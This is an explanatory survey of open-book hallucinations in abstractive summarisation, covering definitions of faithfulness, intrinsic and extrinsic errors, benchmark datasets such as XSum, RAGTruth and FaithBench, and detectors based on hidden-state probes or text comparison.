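# Open-Book Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarisation, and Whether Detectors That Read a Model's Internal States Can Find Them

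## What is an open-book hallucination?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can condense a long document into a few sentences. Some of those sentences contain claims that the document does not support, even though the model had the whole text in its input. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines hallucination as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source the model received. An open-book hallucination is content that is unfaithful to a document in the model's input. A closed-book hallucination is a false statement that a model produces from memory, with no document supplied.

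Suppose a local newspaper prints this (invented) item:

> Eastmere town council voted on Tuesday to close the Harbour Road bridge for repairs. The work will start in March and cost £3.2 million. Until the bridge reopens, drivers will have to use the ferry.

Someone asks a model to summarise a document, and it writes: "Eastmere will shut the Harbour Road bridge in March for £3.2 million of repairs, after a lorry damaged it last year." The same person then asks the model, without giving it a document, when the Golden Gate Bridge opened. It answers 1927, but the bridge opened in 1937.

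A checker can identify the lorry as a hallucination from the article alone, which mentions no lorry and gives no reason for the repairs. Even if a lorry did hit the bridge, the summary misreports the article. Catching the wrong year requires a fact about the world, since there is no source to consult. An open-book hallucination is therefore generated content that the supplied source does not support, whether or not it is true, while a closed-book hallucination has to be false.

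In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) offer a general scheme for this. They argue that every test of hallucination depends on a reference world, which determines what counts as true, a view function, which determines how much of that world the model can see, and a conflict policy, which determines which information prevails in a disagreement. When a model summarises a company's earnings report, the reference world is the report, the model sees all of it, and no outside knowledge may override it. When a model is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and is given no document, the reference world is the record of the prize, and the model sees none of it. Whether a sentence is a hallucination can therefore depend on the choice of reference world. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London"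 and, when asked where he lives, replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher in summarisation might count that reply as a hallucination, but one who studies questions about the world might not.

*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), a method for tracing unsupported claims, counts a claim as fully supported when the source strongly implies all of it, so that a careful reader would infer it without assumptions or outside knowledge. Claims that the source contradicts, only weakly implies or never mentions are "not fully supported". A third verdict, "inconclusive", covers sources that are themselves ambiguous. The claim about the lorry is not fully supported because the article never mentions a lorry. If the summary had moved the closure to April, that claim would also be not fully supported, because the article contradicts it.

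### New wording and two places to draw on

A summariser that only copied sentences could not have introduced the lorry. *Neural Language Generation* (2020), a survey, separates extractive summarisation, which joins relevant portions of the input, from abstractive summarisation, which composes new sentences. An extractive summary can mislead by omission, but each of its sentences appears in the source. An abstractive summary paraphrases, merges and generalises, which people generally want from a summary, but doing so can also introduce errors.

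Looking for new words is not enough to find the errors in a summary. *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* (2018) measures novelty as the share of a summary's distinct word sequences that do not occur in the source. The Eastmere summary has 21 distinct words, and 9 of them are absent from the article. Seven of the nine make up the invented clause about the lorry, but the other two, "shut" and "of", belong to a good paraphrase. A summary could also be unfaithful without any new words, for example if it moved the ferry to March and the repairs to some later date, so a detector has to take account of meaning.

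The new sentences can draw on both the source and parametric knowledge, the information that training has left in the model's parameters. Parameters are the numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) measured parametric knowledge by giving models quiz questions and nothing else. The best model, with about 11 billion parameters, answered 61.6% of the official TriviaQA test questions correctly. The paper notes that such a model "hallucinates realistic-looking answers" when it is unsure.

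Giving a model a document does not stop it from drawing on what it learned in training. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested small open models, whose training text is public, on question answering with and without a supporting passage. A passage containing the answer raised every model's accuracy, but even with the passage, the models did better on questions whose answers had also appeared in their training data. These results cover only short answers, and questions about often-mentioned facts may simply be easier, but the results fit the view that models use the passage and their memory at the same time. *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023) takes the same view of summarisation, suggesting that models may attend too little to the supplied text compared with what they learned before. It proposes lowering the probability of outputs that this prior knowledge favours.

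Either store can produce an unfaithful sentence. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a passage in which a man named Deckard can now buy his wife Iran a Nubian goat. The summary "Deckard can purchase a goat in Iran" mishandles the source by turning a person into a country. The summary "A Nubian goat is a British domestic goat breed" adds a fact that CH-Wang and colleagues accept as true but that the passage does not contain. They count both as hallucinations because they use the word for any ungrounded text, even if it is true.

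### Closed-domain is not closed-book

The terms "open-book" and "closed-book" come from examinations. Roberts and colleagues compared a system that may look things up to a student in an open-book exam, and a model that must answer from its parameters to a student who has had to memorise the material. *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) applied these terms to hallucinations. The right answer is in the supplied text in the paper's open-book setting, and in the model's parameters in its closed-book setting. One open-book item is a passage deliberately altered to say that a human cell has 2 chromosomes in total. The model has memorised the true number, 46, but Simhi and colleagues label that answer a hallucination because the task was to answer from the passage.

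Much of the literature uses other names for roughly the same thing. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, use the term "contextual hallucination" for cases where the input contains the correct facts and the model still gets them wrong. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) uses "faithfulness hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the source, whether or not it is factually correct. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses "closed domain" hallucination for cases where the user tells the model to use only the information in a given context and the model makes up extra information. The report's example is a summary that includes information that was not in the article. Metropolitansky and Larson use "closed-domain hallucination detection" and "faithfulness evaluation" interchangeably.

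"Closed-domain" and "closed-book" have nearly opposite meanings. In a closed-domain task, the model must stay within the supplied material, so the task is open-book. "Open-domain" is more confusing because sources use it differently. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* uses "open-domain hallucination" for a confident false claim about the world made without reference to any input, which is the closed-book case. Roberts and colleagues, writing about question answering, say that an "open-domain" system usually searches a collection of documents, and they compare it to a student with an open book.

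The definition of hallucination can vary even within one paper. *The HalluRAG Dataset* (Ridder and Schilling, 2024) presents a dataset for training detectors on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds passages and places them in the model's input. It defines an open-domain hallucination as a statement with no grounding in the model's parametric knowledge or training data, and a closed-domain one as a statement with no grounding in the provided context. These definitions match OpenAI's, except that OpenAI defines open-domain hallucinations relative to the world rather than the training data. But the paper's general definition covers only statements grounded in neither the model's knowledge or training data nor the context. Under that definition, the sentence about the British goat breed would not be a hallucination if the fact had appeared in the training data, although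 it is a standard example of one in summarisation research.

Ridder and Schilling avoid the conflict by asking about facts from Wikipedia that appeared only after 22 February 2024, too late for the models they tested to have learned them. For each question they built one prompt with the relevant passage and another with an unrelated one. When a model invents an answer to the second prompt, the passage it was given doesn't contain the correct answer. Summarisation is somewhat different, because the source always contains what the model is supposed to write about.

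These differences matter because a comparison of scores across hallucination benchmarks is partly a comparison of definitions, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns. The names for subtypes also vary in meaning. "Extrinsic" usually describes content that the source neither supports nor contradicts, but *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses it for content that is not grounded in the training data.

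The two kinds of error also differ in principle. Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), give a statistical argument that certain models must produce some false statements when they answer from memory. They see no clear argument of that sort for closed-domain errors, because a system that can compare its output with the source can filter the mistakes out. They consider this consistent with OpenAI's internal tests, in which GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations and 19 points higher at avoiding open-domain ones. OpenAI measured the two differently, so the gap between 29 and 19 is weak evidence, but the argument about filtering does not depend on it.

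### What there is to read inside a model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It generates one token at a time, adding each new token to the input for the next. The model has a stack of layers between input and output. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, a list of thousands of numbers called the token's hidden state at that layer. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer changes this vector in two steps. Attention first adds a vector computed from the token and those before it. A feed-forward network, which works on each token separately, then adds another. CH-Wang and colleagues take a reading after each step, so they get 2L readings per token from a model with L layers.

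Attention is the only step that moves information from one token to another, so anything the summary takes from the article must pass through it. Each layer runs multiple attention heads in parallel. For the current token, each head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens so far, and these shares are the attention weights. Just before the model writes "lorry", one head might place 0.7 of its weight on the article and 0.3 on the summary so far. Llama-2-7B, which many of the experiments use, has 1,024 heads by Chuang and colleagues' count, and each produces a new set of weights at every token. A large weight shows which tokens a head attends to, but not what the head does with the information from them.

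To learn whether the hidden states contain a sign of error, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state as its input. The simplest is the linear probe, which CH-Wang and colleagues write as

p = σ(w·h + b).

Here h is the hidden state of one token at one layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. To compute w·h, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts w·h + b into a number between 0 and 1, and this number, p, is the estimated probability that the token belongs to a hallucination. For example, if h = (0.9, 0.3), w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, then w·h + b = 1.8 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.0, and p is about 0.73.

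The values of w and b are learned from labelled examples. CH-Wang and colleagues had annotators mark the shortest spans of text that would have to change to make a response faithful. Tokens inside a marked span are labelled 1 and all others 0, so in the Eastmere summary the tokens in "after a lorry damaged it last year" would be labelled 1. Training adjusts w and b, but not the language model, until p is high for tokens labelled 1 and low for those labelled 0. A linear probe can do very little computation, so if it works on summaries it wasn't trained on, the hidden state must already contain information that correlates with the labels, in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. Larger classifiers, such as the four-layer network of Ridder and Schilling, can find more complex patterns, so their success is weaker evidence that the model represents the error in a simple form.

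A model's hidden states depend only on the text, so one can recompute them after the summary is written by feeding the source and summary back through the model, a procedure called forced decoding. The summary can even come from a different model than the one whose states the probe reads. The method always requires access to the internal states of the model that the probe reads. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of detectors, therefore describes such "white-box" methods as better suited to open models than to commercial ones that users reach only through an online interface. Text-based checkers don't have this restriction because they use only the source and the summary.

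### How to score a detector

In a hypothetical example, a detector gives ten summaries scores between 0 and 1, where a higher score means a summary is more suspect. The four summaries with an unsupported statement score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the six without one score 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1.

If the detector flags every summary that scores 0.5 or above, it flags five summaries, three of which are faulty. Its precision, the share of flagged summaries that are faulty, is 3/5, or 0.60. Its recall, the share of faulty summaries that it flags, is 3/4, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67. All three figures depend on the threshold.

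AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty summary scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. The four faulty and six sound summaries form 24 such pairs. The faulty summaries that scored 0.9 and 0.8 each outscore all six sound ones, the one that scored 0.6 outscores five, and the one that scored 0.3 outscores three. The faulty summary therefore scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

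F1 depends heavily on the base rate, the share of cases that contain an error. In the data of CH-Wang and colleagues, 28% of the summaries that a model wrote contained a hallucination, compared with 70% of its replies in a dialogue task. A detector that flags every response would score an F1 of 0.44 on those summaries and 0.82 on the dialogues. F1 scores from different tasks are therefore hard to compare, and an F1 score means little without its base rate. Flagging every response does not earn a high AUROC, since a detector that gives every response the same score gets 0.5.

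### The question for internal-state detectors

CH-Wang and colleagues give a reason to expect that a model's hidden states carry a detectable sign when a summary it is writing or reading contains something the source doesn't support. Earlier work had found that hidden states encode information about the model's own output, such as how likely a coming answer is to be correct. A checker that sees only the finished text has no direct access to this information. But much of that earlier work studied models with no document in their input, so its probes measured the state of a model's memory. In that setting, a model that makes up a date may well show some trace of not knowing it.

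It is less obvious what trace an unfaithful summary would leave. A model that adds the goat's breed may know that fact. Its hidden states would then show no sign of ignorance, and a detector would need them to show where the fact came from. A model that has mistaken Iran for a country might process its incorrect sentence just as it processes a faithful one. Because the source is available, comparing it with the summary is an alternative to looking for any such trace, and it requires no access to the model.

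## Why is an unfaithful summary different from an invented fact?

Factuality is whether a sentence is true of the world, and faithfulness is whether its source supports it, so a sentence can have either property without the other. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2025) counts a claim as true if established knowledge supports it, and as faithful if it follows from the passages the model received.

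Suppose that the Eastmere newspaper misprinted the cost of the bridge repairs, which is really £2.3 million. Suppose also that the bridge opened in 1931, which the article does not mention, and that no lorry ever hit it. Sentences in a summary could then combine the two properties in four ways:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "The bridge will close for repairs." | "The repairs will cost £3.2 million." |
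| **Unfaithful** | "The bridge opened in 1931." | "A lorry damaged the bridge last year." |

The sentence about the cost is a faithful summary of a false source. It misinforms the reader, but the newspaper made the mistake, and comparing the summary with the article could not reveal it. Fadeeva and colleagues deliberately produced such cases by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite half of the passages in a question-answering test with plausible errors, such as altered dates and places. The aim was to encourage answers that followed the passage but were wrong.

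The sentence about 1931 is a true addition. In another of their datasets, small language models answered 76 questions and were given three Wikipedia passages for each. Of the claims made by one of these models, Llama 3B Instruct, 91% were true but only 37% were faithful. The prompt had asked for equal numbers of claims from the passages and from the model's own knowledge, so we can't estimate from these figures how often a summariser adds facts. But they show that a text can be almost entirely true and mostly unfaithful.

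### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, distinguish two ways a summary can be unfaithful. It can misrepresent information in the source, which they call an intrinsic error, or add information that a reader could not infer from the source, which they call an extrinsic error.

Their example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just become the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The article names Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival and Boris Johnson as the current mayor. One model's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan has been chosen as the candidate". Khan, the office of mayor and the choice of a candidate all appear in the article, but the model combined them wrongly, so "former London mayor" is an intrinsic error. Another model made an extrinsic error by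 calling Goldsmith "Nigel", a name that appears nowhere in the article.

An intrinsic error can occur without any invented material. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) shows that even a summary made of copied sentences can misrepresent its source, such as when a pronoun ends up next to the wrong noun. For example, an article might say that the harbour master opposed a plan, then introduce an engineer, then report that "she called the bridge unsafe". A summary that drops the middle sentence attributes the engineer's view to the harbour master.

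Both intrinsic and extrinsic errors can be factually true. One summary of the Goldsmith article correctly dated the election to 2016, which was an extrinsic error because the article did not give the year. Maynez and colleagues describe an article that mentions both Barack Obama and the office of the US president without connecting them. A summary that says "President Obama" makes an intrinsic error because the article doesn't support that connection, even though it is correct.

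To measure how often summarisers made these errors, the researchers drew 500 articles at random from the test portion of XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles, each paired with a one-sentence introduction written by a journalist. They collected five summaries per article, four from different models and one from the BBC. Three trained annotators marked the unsupported spans in all 2,500 summaries and labelled each one intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as unfaithful if all three marked at least one word in common.

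By this measure, between 73% and 79% of each model's summaries were unfaithful, with extrinsic errors in 63% to 72% of all its summaries and intrinsic errors in 17% to 20%. Annotators then used Wikipedia and Google Search to check whether the unfaithful summaries were true. All three annotators judged only 3% to 11% of each model's unfaithful summaries to be true. The highest share came from a model that had started from BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text.

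These figures are now mainly of historical interest, though the definitions of intrinsic and extrinsic errors are still used. The models date from 2020 or earlier, and an XSum summary is a single new sentence, which leaves little room for copying. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) judged about 6% of the sentences in GPT-5's summaries unfaithful. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a summary with several sentences has several chances to contain an error.

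### Reference summaries that go beyond the article

The BBC's own introductions were about as unfaithful as the models' summaries. Annotators found unsupported content in 76.9% of the introductions, and it was mostly extrinsic. This content can still be true, because a journalist may give a person's full name or the year in the introduction and never repeat it. XSum treats the introduction as a summary of the text that follows, so a detail that appears only in the introduction counts as unsupported.

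Maynez and colleagues identify this mismatch as a cause of extrinsic errors. Training adjusts a summariser to make each word of the reference summary more probable, given the article. When the reference contains a first name that the article lacks, training rewards the model for supplying a name from elsewhere, even if the model has no information about which name is right.

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, tested the effect of such references on BART, a pretrained language model. They sorted XSum's training examples into about 50,000 clean ones, where every entity (a name, place, date or number) in the reference also appears in the article, and about 150,000 potentially noisy ones. They then trained BART on different mixtures of the two. The more noisy examples they used, the fewer of the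 entities in BART's summaries were true, according to a classifier they had built. But when the size of the training set was fixed, using more noisy examples raised the summaries' scores on ROUGE, a standard measure of how many words a summary shares with the reference. A developer who selected models by ROUGE alone could therefore have chosen less accurate ones.

Noisy references explain only part of the problem. Intrinsic errors appeared in 7.4% of the BBC introductions but in at least 16.9% of each model's summaries, so the models can't have learned all of these errors by imitating the introductions. Ding and colleagues didn't train their newer models on XSum. They gave the models a passage and told them to use nothing else, but the models still wrote unfaithful sentences.

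### Telling true additions from false ones

Cao and colleagues also asked whether a model's probabilities could separate true additions from false ones. One article they used reports that a dog walker found an injured chameleon in Marl Park, and quotes RSPCA Cymru, a Welsh animal charity. BART's summary placed the park in Cardiff, which is correct but not in the article. Another article covers the first anniversary of a siege in Sydney. BART's summary placed the siege at the "Waverley cafe", which is false and also not in the article.

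The method starts by removing the entity from the summary, which leaves "A chameleon that was found in a ___ park has been put down". A language model that sees only this remaining text, c, estimates how likely the missing entity e is. This is the prior probability:

p_prior(e) = P(e | c)

A second model sees the source document, S, as well, and its estimate is the posterior probability:

p_post(e) = P(e | c, S)

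If the entity has several tokens, each model computes the probability of every token given the ones before it and multiplies the results. Cao and colleagues trained the second model by hiding one entity in each reference summary and having the model restore it using the article.

They reasoned that the source should provide evidence for a true addition even if it doesn't state the addition outright. For example, the mentions of Marl Park and a Welsh charity make Cardiff a better guess than it would be from the sentence alone. The source should provide little evidence for a false addition, so its probability should stay low.

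The last step is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which represents each entity by its prior, its posterior and whether it appears in the source. It finds the 20 most similar entities in a labelled set and assigns their majority label. One version predicts whether the entity is unfaithful, and another predicts whether it is false.

The labels cover 2,838 entities in 800 BART summaries of XSum articles. Annotators found that the source supported 1,921 of them. Another 441 were true additions, and 421 were labelled false, including those the annotators could neither confirm nor refute online. The remaining 55 were intrinsic errors, which the researchers excluded.

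So about half of the added entities were true, whereas Maynez and colleagues had found that at most 11% of unfaithful summaries were true. BART was a newer model, but the difference also depends on what each study counted. One summary in the earlier study added the correct year, 2016, but also a nonexistent MP, "Zac Goldwin". Maynez and colleagues would count the whole summary as false, while Cao and colleagues would count one true addition and one false one.

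The average posterior was 0.76 for supported entities, 0.60 for true additions and 0.13 for false ones. The posterior therefore separates false additions from everything else much better than it separates true additions from supported content. The same pattern appears when the classifiers lose one of their three inputs:

| Inputs | F1 for true or false | F1 for faithful or unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
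| All three | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Without the posterior | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Without the prior | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Without the check for the entity in the source | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Removing the posterior makes the classifier worse at predicting truth but hardly affects how well it predicts faithfulness. For faithfulness, simply looking the entity up in the source scored 0.917, compared with 0.919 for the full classifier. This is good evidence that probabilities and comparison with the source measure different things, at least for names and numbers.

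The lookup would do worse on the intrinsic errors that Cao and colleagues excluded. In one, the article says that a man from Swansea died when a power station collapsed, and the summary says the power station was in Swansea. Because "Swansea" appears in the article, the lookup would not flag the error.

Many of the true additions seem to have come from XSum itself. When Cao and colleagues trained another posterior model on news from CNN and the Daily Mail, it gave a low probability to many true additions that the XSum model had scored highly. Training on XSum may therefore have taught BART some of the facts it added, as well as the tendency to add them.

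### Is a true addition a fault?

Maynez and colleagues think that a summary may contain true additions if they improve it. They point out that a good sports report draws on the writer's understanding of the game. Cao and colleagues agree. In their example, an article mentions only "Mr Juncker", and BART's summary calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker, which helps a reader who doesn't recognise the surname. They then trained a summariser with a penalty for false entities but not for true additions. By their classifier's count, the share of true entities rose from 82.8% to 90.1%, and the share of true additions from 21.4% to 24.0%.

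Fadeeva and colleagues go further for question answering. They argue that false claims matter more than unsupported ones there, so a correct statement should not count as a hallucination merely because the retrieved passages don't support it.

Akani, Favre and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing named entity hallucination risk to ensure faithful summary generation*, take a stricter view. They accept "USA" in the summary of an article about New York, because a reader can infer it, but they count an entity as a hallucination if a reader would need knowledge of the world beyond general understanding to accept it. In a sample of BART summaries, annotators applying this rule rejected 71% of the entities that did not appear in the source article. Some of the rejected entities may well have been true, so this figure does not contradict the finding that half of such additions were true.

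There is also a practical argument for strictness. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract or a witness statement usually wants to know what that document says. If the summary adds a true fact from elsewhere, it can mislead them about the document, and they can't tell without reading the original.

Whether a detail in a summary is an inference or an addition can depend on the reader. Ding and colleagues discuss an article which says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986. A model's summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Someone who follows golf would take the two statements to mean the same thing, because the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket. Other readers would have to look that up.

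Ding and colleagues therefore give such sentences their own category, "Out-Dependent". A sentence is Out-Dependent if the document alone does not imply it but the document and outside knowledge together do. If the two together don't imply it, the sentence is contradicting when the document implies the opposite and fabricated otherwise. In their dataset of 2,044 summary sentences, about 9% were Out-Dependent and 15% were unfaithful. An earlier dataset, FaithBench, had a "benign" label for additions that a reader would find acceptable, but Ding and colleagues consider that definition too subjective to apply consistently.

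Whether a summary may add true information that isn't in its source depends on what the summary is for. A test of detectors should still label true additions separately from false ones. Otherwise, a high score could mean that the detector recognises falsehoods, unsupported content or a mix of the two.

### Taking the source away

If unfaithfulness is a relation to a source, a detector should do much worse when it can't see the source. Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, tested this with a text-based checker. They trained DeBERTa, a language model suited to classifying text, on *HaluEval* (2023), a dataset in which ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated examples. Half of the examples in each task were hallucinated. The researchers then removed the source from the test examples and ran the same classifier again, without retraining it:

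| Task | F1 with the source | F1 without the source |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Question answering | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Dialogue | 0.82 | 0.79 |

For summaries, an F1 of 0.73 is only slightly better than no detection, because a detector that flags every example gets 0.67 when half of them are hallucinated. This classifier needed to compare the summary with its source, whereas for question answering it could do almost as well from the question and answer alone.

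The score of 0.96 without the passage is poor evidence that false answers in general can be recognised without the source text. Chundru and Biswas suggest that the classifier notices implausible names or numbers in many of the wrong answers, but it may instead be detecting differences in how the answers were written. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) points out that people wrote the correct answers in the dataset and a model wrote the wrong ones. The wrong answers are also longer by 11.6 tokens on average, although the instructions to ChatGPT allowed only about five extra words. Choosing the shortest answer scores 95.9 out of 100, and a classifier that sees only which words an answer contains reaches an AUROC of 0.966. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also finds that hallucinated answers in this dataset tend to be longer.

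The drop for summaries is also limited evidence. The classifier had always seen a source during training, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input. A classifier trained on summaries alone might have found other clues to ChatGPT's writing. And because the errors are synthetic, the experiment can't show how large the drop would be for errors summarisers make on their own.

### What this means for detection

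A detector that recognised every falsehood could still miss much of what is unfaithful. In Cao and colleagues' data, it would flag the 421 false additions but miss the 441 true ones. A detector of low confidence would have similar trouble, since the true additions had an average posterior of 0.60. As with the goat's breed, a model that has learned where Marl Park is may show no sign of ignorance or falsehood.

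This problem may grow as models improve. Ding and colleagues judged 6% of GPT-5's sentences unfaithful and placed another 16% in a "Not Sure" category. Across their whole dataset, that category consists mostly of Out-Dependent sentences. Most of what such a model adds to the source may be true.

A detector that looks for falsehood can also raise false alarms. If a model has learned from other reports that the Eastmere repairs will cost £2.3 million, its hidden states might represent the source's misprinted £3.2 million as false. The detector would then flag that figure, even though a faithful summary has to repeat it.

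## How are unfaithful summaries found and counted?

To train or test a detector, researchers need summaries that have already been checked against their sources. They can pay people to mark the errors that models make, which is slow, or ask a model to write errors deliberately. The choice affects what a detector learns, because a detector will use any difference between the faulty and sound examples, even one unrelated to the source.

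### News articles without labels

Much of the text comes from two news datasets, XSum and CNN/DailyMail. CNN/DailyMail pairs about 300,000 articles with the bullet-point highlights that appeared beside them. These highlights stay closer to the article's wording than XSum's BBC introductions do, so summarisers trained on them copy more from the article.

Neither collection contains judgments of faithfulness. Both were built to train summarisation models, so anyone testing a detector on their articles has to label some summaries first. AggreFact, a common test, gathers such labels from earlier studies. Its most used subset covers summaries by T5, BART and PEGASUS, which are all older than ChatGPT. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) warn in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that these summaries may be a poor guide to the subtler errors of newer models.

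### Errors that people marked

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, labelled errors that models had made by themselves. They gave the same 2,965 inputs to six models from 2023 and collected 17,790 responses. For 943 of the inputs, the models had to summarise a news article, and about two-thirds of these articles came from CNN/DailyMail. For the rest, they had to either answer an everyday question from three retrieved passages or describe a restaurant or bar from structured data.

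Two annotators read each response separately and marked every span that the source did not support. They labelled each span as either a conflict with the source or baseless information, which is roughly the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic errors. They also labelled each span as evident or subtle. One answer in the corpus recommends 3D ultrasounds "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". The source passage recommends weeks 20 to 32 but gives weeks 24 to 30 for the best pictures, so this is an evident conflict.

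The annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of spans, and large differences went to a third review. A detector trained to reproduce the spans therefore learns boundaries that careful readers often disagree about.

Niu and colleagues count details that a summary adds to the article as errors, even if they are true. For example, if a summary names a local police officer whom the article doesn't name, the annotators mark the name even if it may be right. They do this because models often get such details wrong and the information they learned may be out of date. These spans also carry an extra mark, so researchers can separate possibly true additions from other errors.

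The six models made errors at very different rates:

| Model | Summaries with an error |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6% |
| GPT-4 | 8% |
| Llama-2-70B | 22% |
| Llama-2-13B | 31% |
| Llama-2-7B | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 65% |

This gives a detector a shortcut. By the counts in the corpus, a detector that ignored the source, recognised which model had written each summary, and ranked the summaries by that model's error rate would have an AUROC of 0.78. The shortcut disappears when a test uses only one model's summaries. The tasks also differ, with errors in 30% of the summaries, 29% of the answers and 69% of the descriptions, so a detector scored on all three together can raise its score by recognising the task.

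Summaries of longer articles also had more unsupported spans. Niu and colleagues divided the summaries into three equal groups by article length. The average per summary was 0.29 for the shortest articles, 0.36 for the middle group and 0.44 for the longest. In question answering, the average was about 0.5 in all three groups.

### Errors written to order

The summarisation part of HaluEval takes articles from CNN/DailyMail and pairs each published summary, which it treats as faithful, with an unfaithful one that ChatGPT was instructed to write. The method is cheap because the instructions to ChatGPT determine the label, so nobody has to check the summaries for errors.

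The drawback is that a detector may do well by recognising ChatGPT's style, as in the question-answering part of the dataset. It is also tested only on the kinds of error that ChatGPT produces on request. Niu and colleagues warn that such artificial errors can differ substantially from natural ones. A high score on HaluEval is thus weak evidence that a detector would work on summaries from a model that was not asked to make errors.

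### Hard cases with four labels

FaithBench is small and difficult by design. It contains 75 articles, each summarised by ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The articles come from a public leaderboard of summarisers run by Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection to businesses. FaithBench's developers chose the articles on which existing detectors disagreed most.

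Human annotators labelled unsupported content "unwanted" if it contradicted the article or had no basis, "benign" if it was missing from the article but supported by world knowledge, and "questionable" if the classification was unclear. Tamber and colleagues gave each summary the worst label chosen by a majority of its annotators. Of the 750 summaries, 396 were unwanted, 67 questionable, 84 benign and 203 consistent with the article. These counts can't be used to estimate how often models make errors, because the selection favoured difficult articles.

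Whoever runs the test must choose how to count benign and questionable content. The original FaithBench evaluation counted benign content as sound and questionable content as faulty. Tamber and colleagues leave both out of their main comparison. A detector that flags true additions would do badly under the original rule, but leaving out benign cases hides this behaviour.

### How text-based checkers work

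Many text-based checkers grew out of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text entails another. The checker receives the source and a claim and estimates the probability that the source supports the claim. MiniCheck is a well-known example. Labelled data was scarce, so MiniCheck used GPT-4 to generate unsupported examples and trained fairly small models on them.

The Eastmere summary is a single sentence: "Eastmere will shut the Harbour Road bridge in March for £3.2 million of repairs, after a lorry damaged it last year." In one common procedure, a language model first splits the sentence into claims. The checker then compares each claim with the article and might return these (invented) probabilities:

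| Claim | Probability of support |
|---|---|
| Eastmere will shut the Harbour Road bridge. | 0.98 |
| The bridge will shut in March. | 0.81 |
| The repairs will cost £3.2 million. | 0.97 |
| A lorry damaged the bridge last year. | 0.03 |

The last step turns the four scores into one verdict. A checker that flags anything below 0.5 would pass this summary if it used the average score, 0.70. If it used the lowest score, 0.03, it would flag the summary and could also identify the lorry as the reason.

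How much of the source a checker reads at once affects whether it can verify the claim about March. One sentence in the article says that the council voted to close the bridge for repairs, and the next says that the work will start in March. SummaC, an early checker, compares individual source sentences with individual summary sentences, but neither of these source sentences is enough to support the claim alone. AlignScore compares larger chunks of text, so it can use both sentences together.

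Taking the lowest score also produces more false alarms for summaries with more claims. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%, of faithful summaries with four claims and 64% of those with twenty.

Span taggers such as LettuceDetect skip the splitting. LettuceDetect reads the source and the response together and estimates how likely each token of the response is to belong to an unsupported span. Neighbouring tokens with high scores form one span, so in the Eastmere summary the tagger should mark only "after a lorry damaged it last year". LettuceDetect was trained on the spans marked in RAGTruth, so its output reflects the annotators' rule that added information is an error even when it is true, and their uncertainty about where an error begins and ends.

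The third approach uses a large language model as a judge. The prompt contains the source, the summary and a definition of faithfulness, and the model outputs a judgement of whether the summary is faithful. Some prompts include an instruction to reason step by step first, and others include a list of claims to verify. A judge needs no special training, but a large one costs much more to run than a small entailment model.

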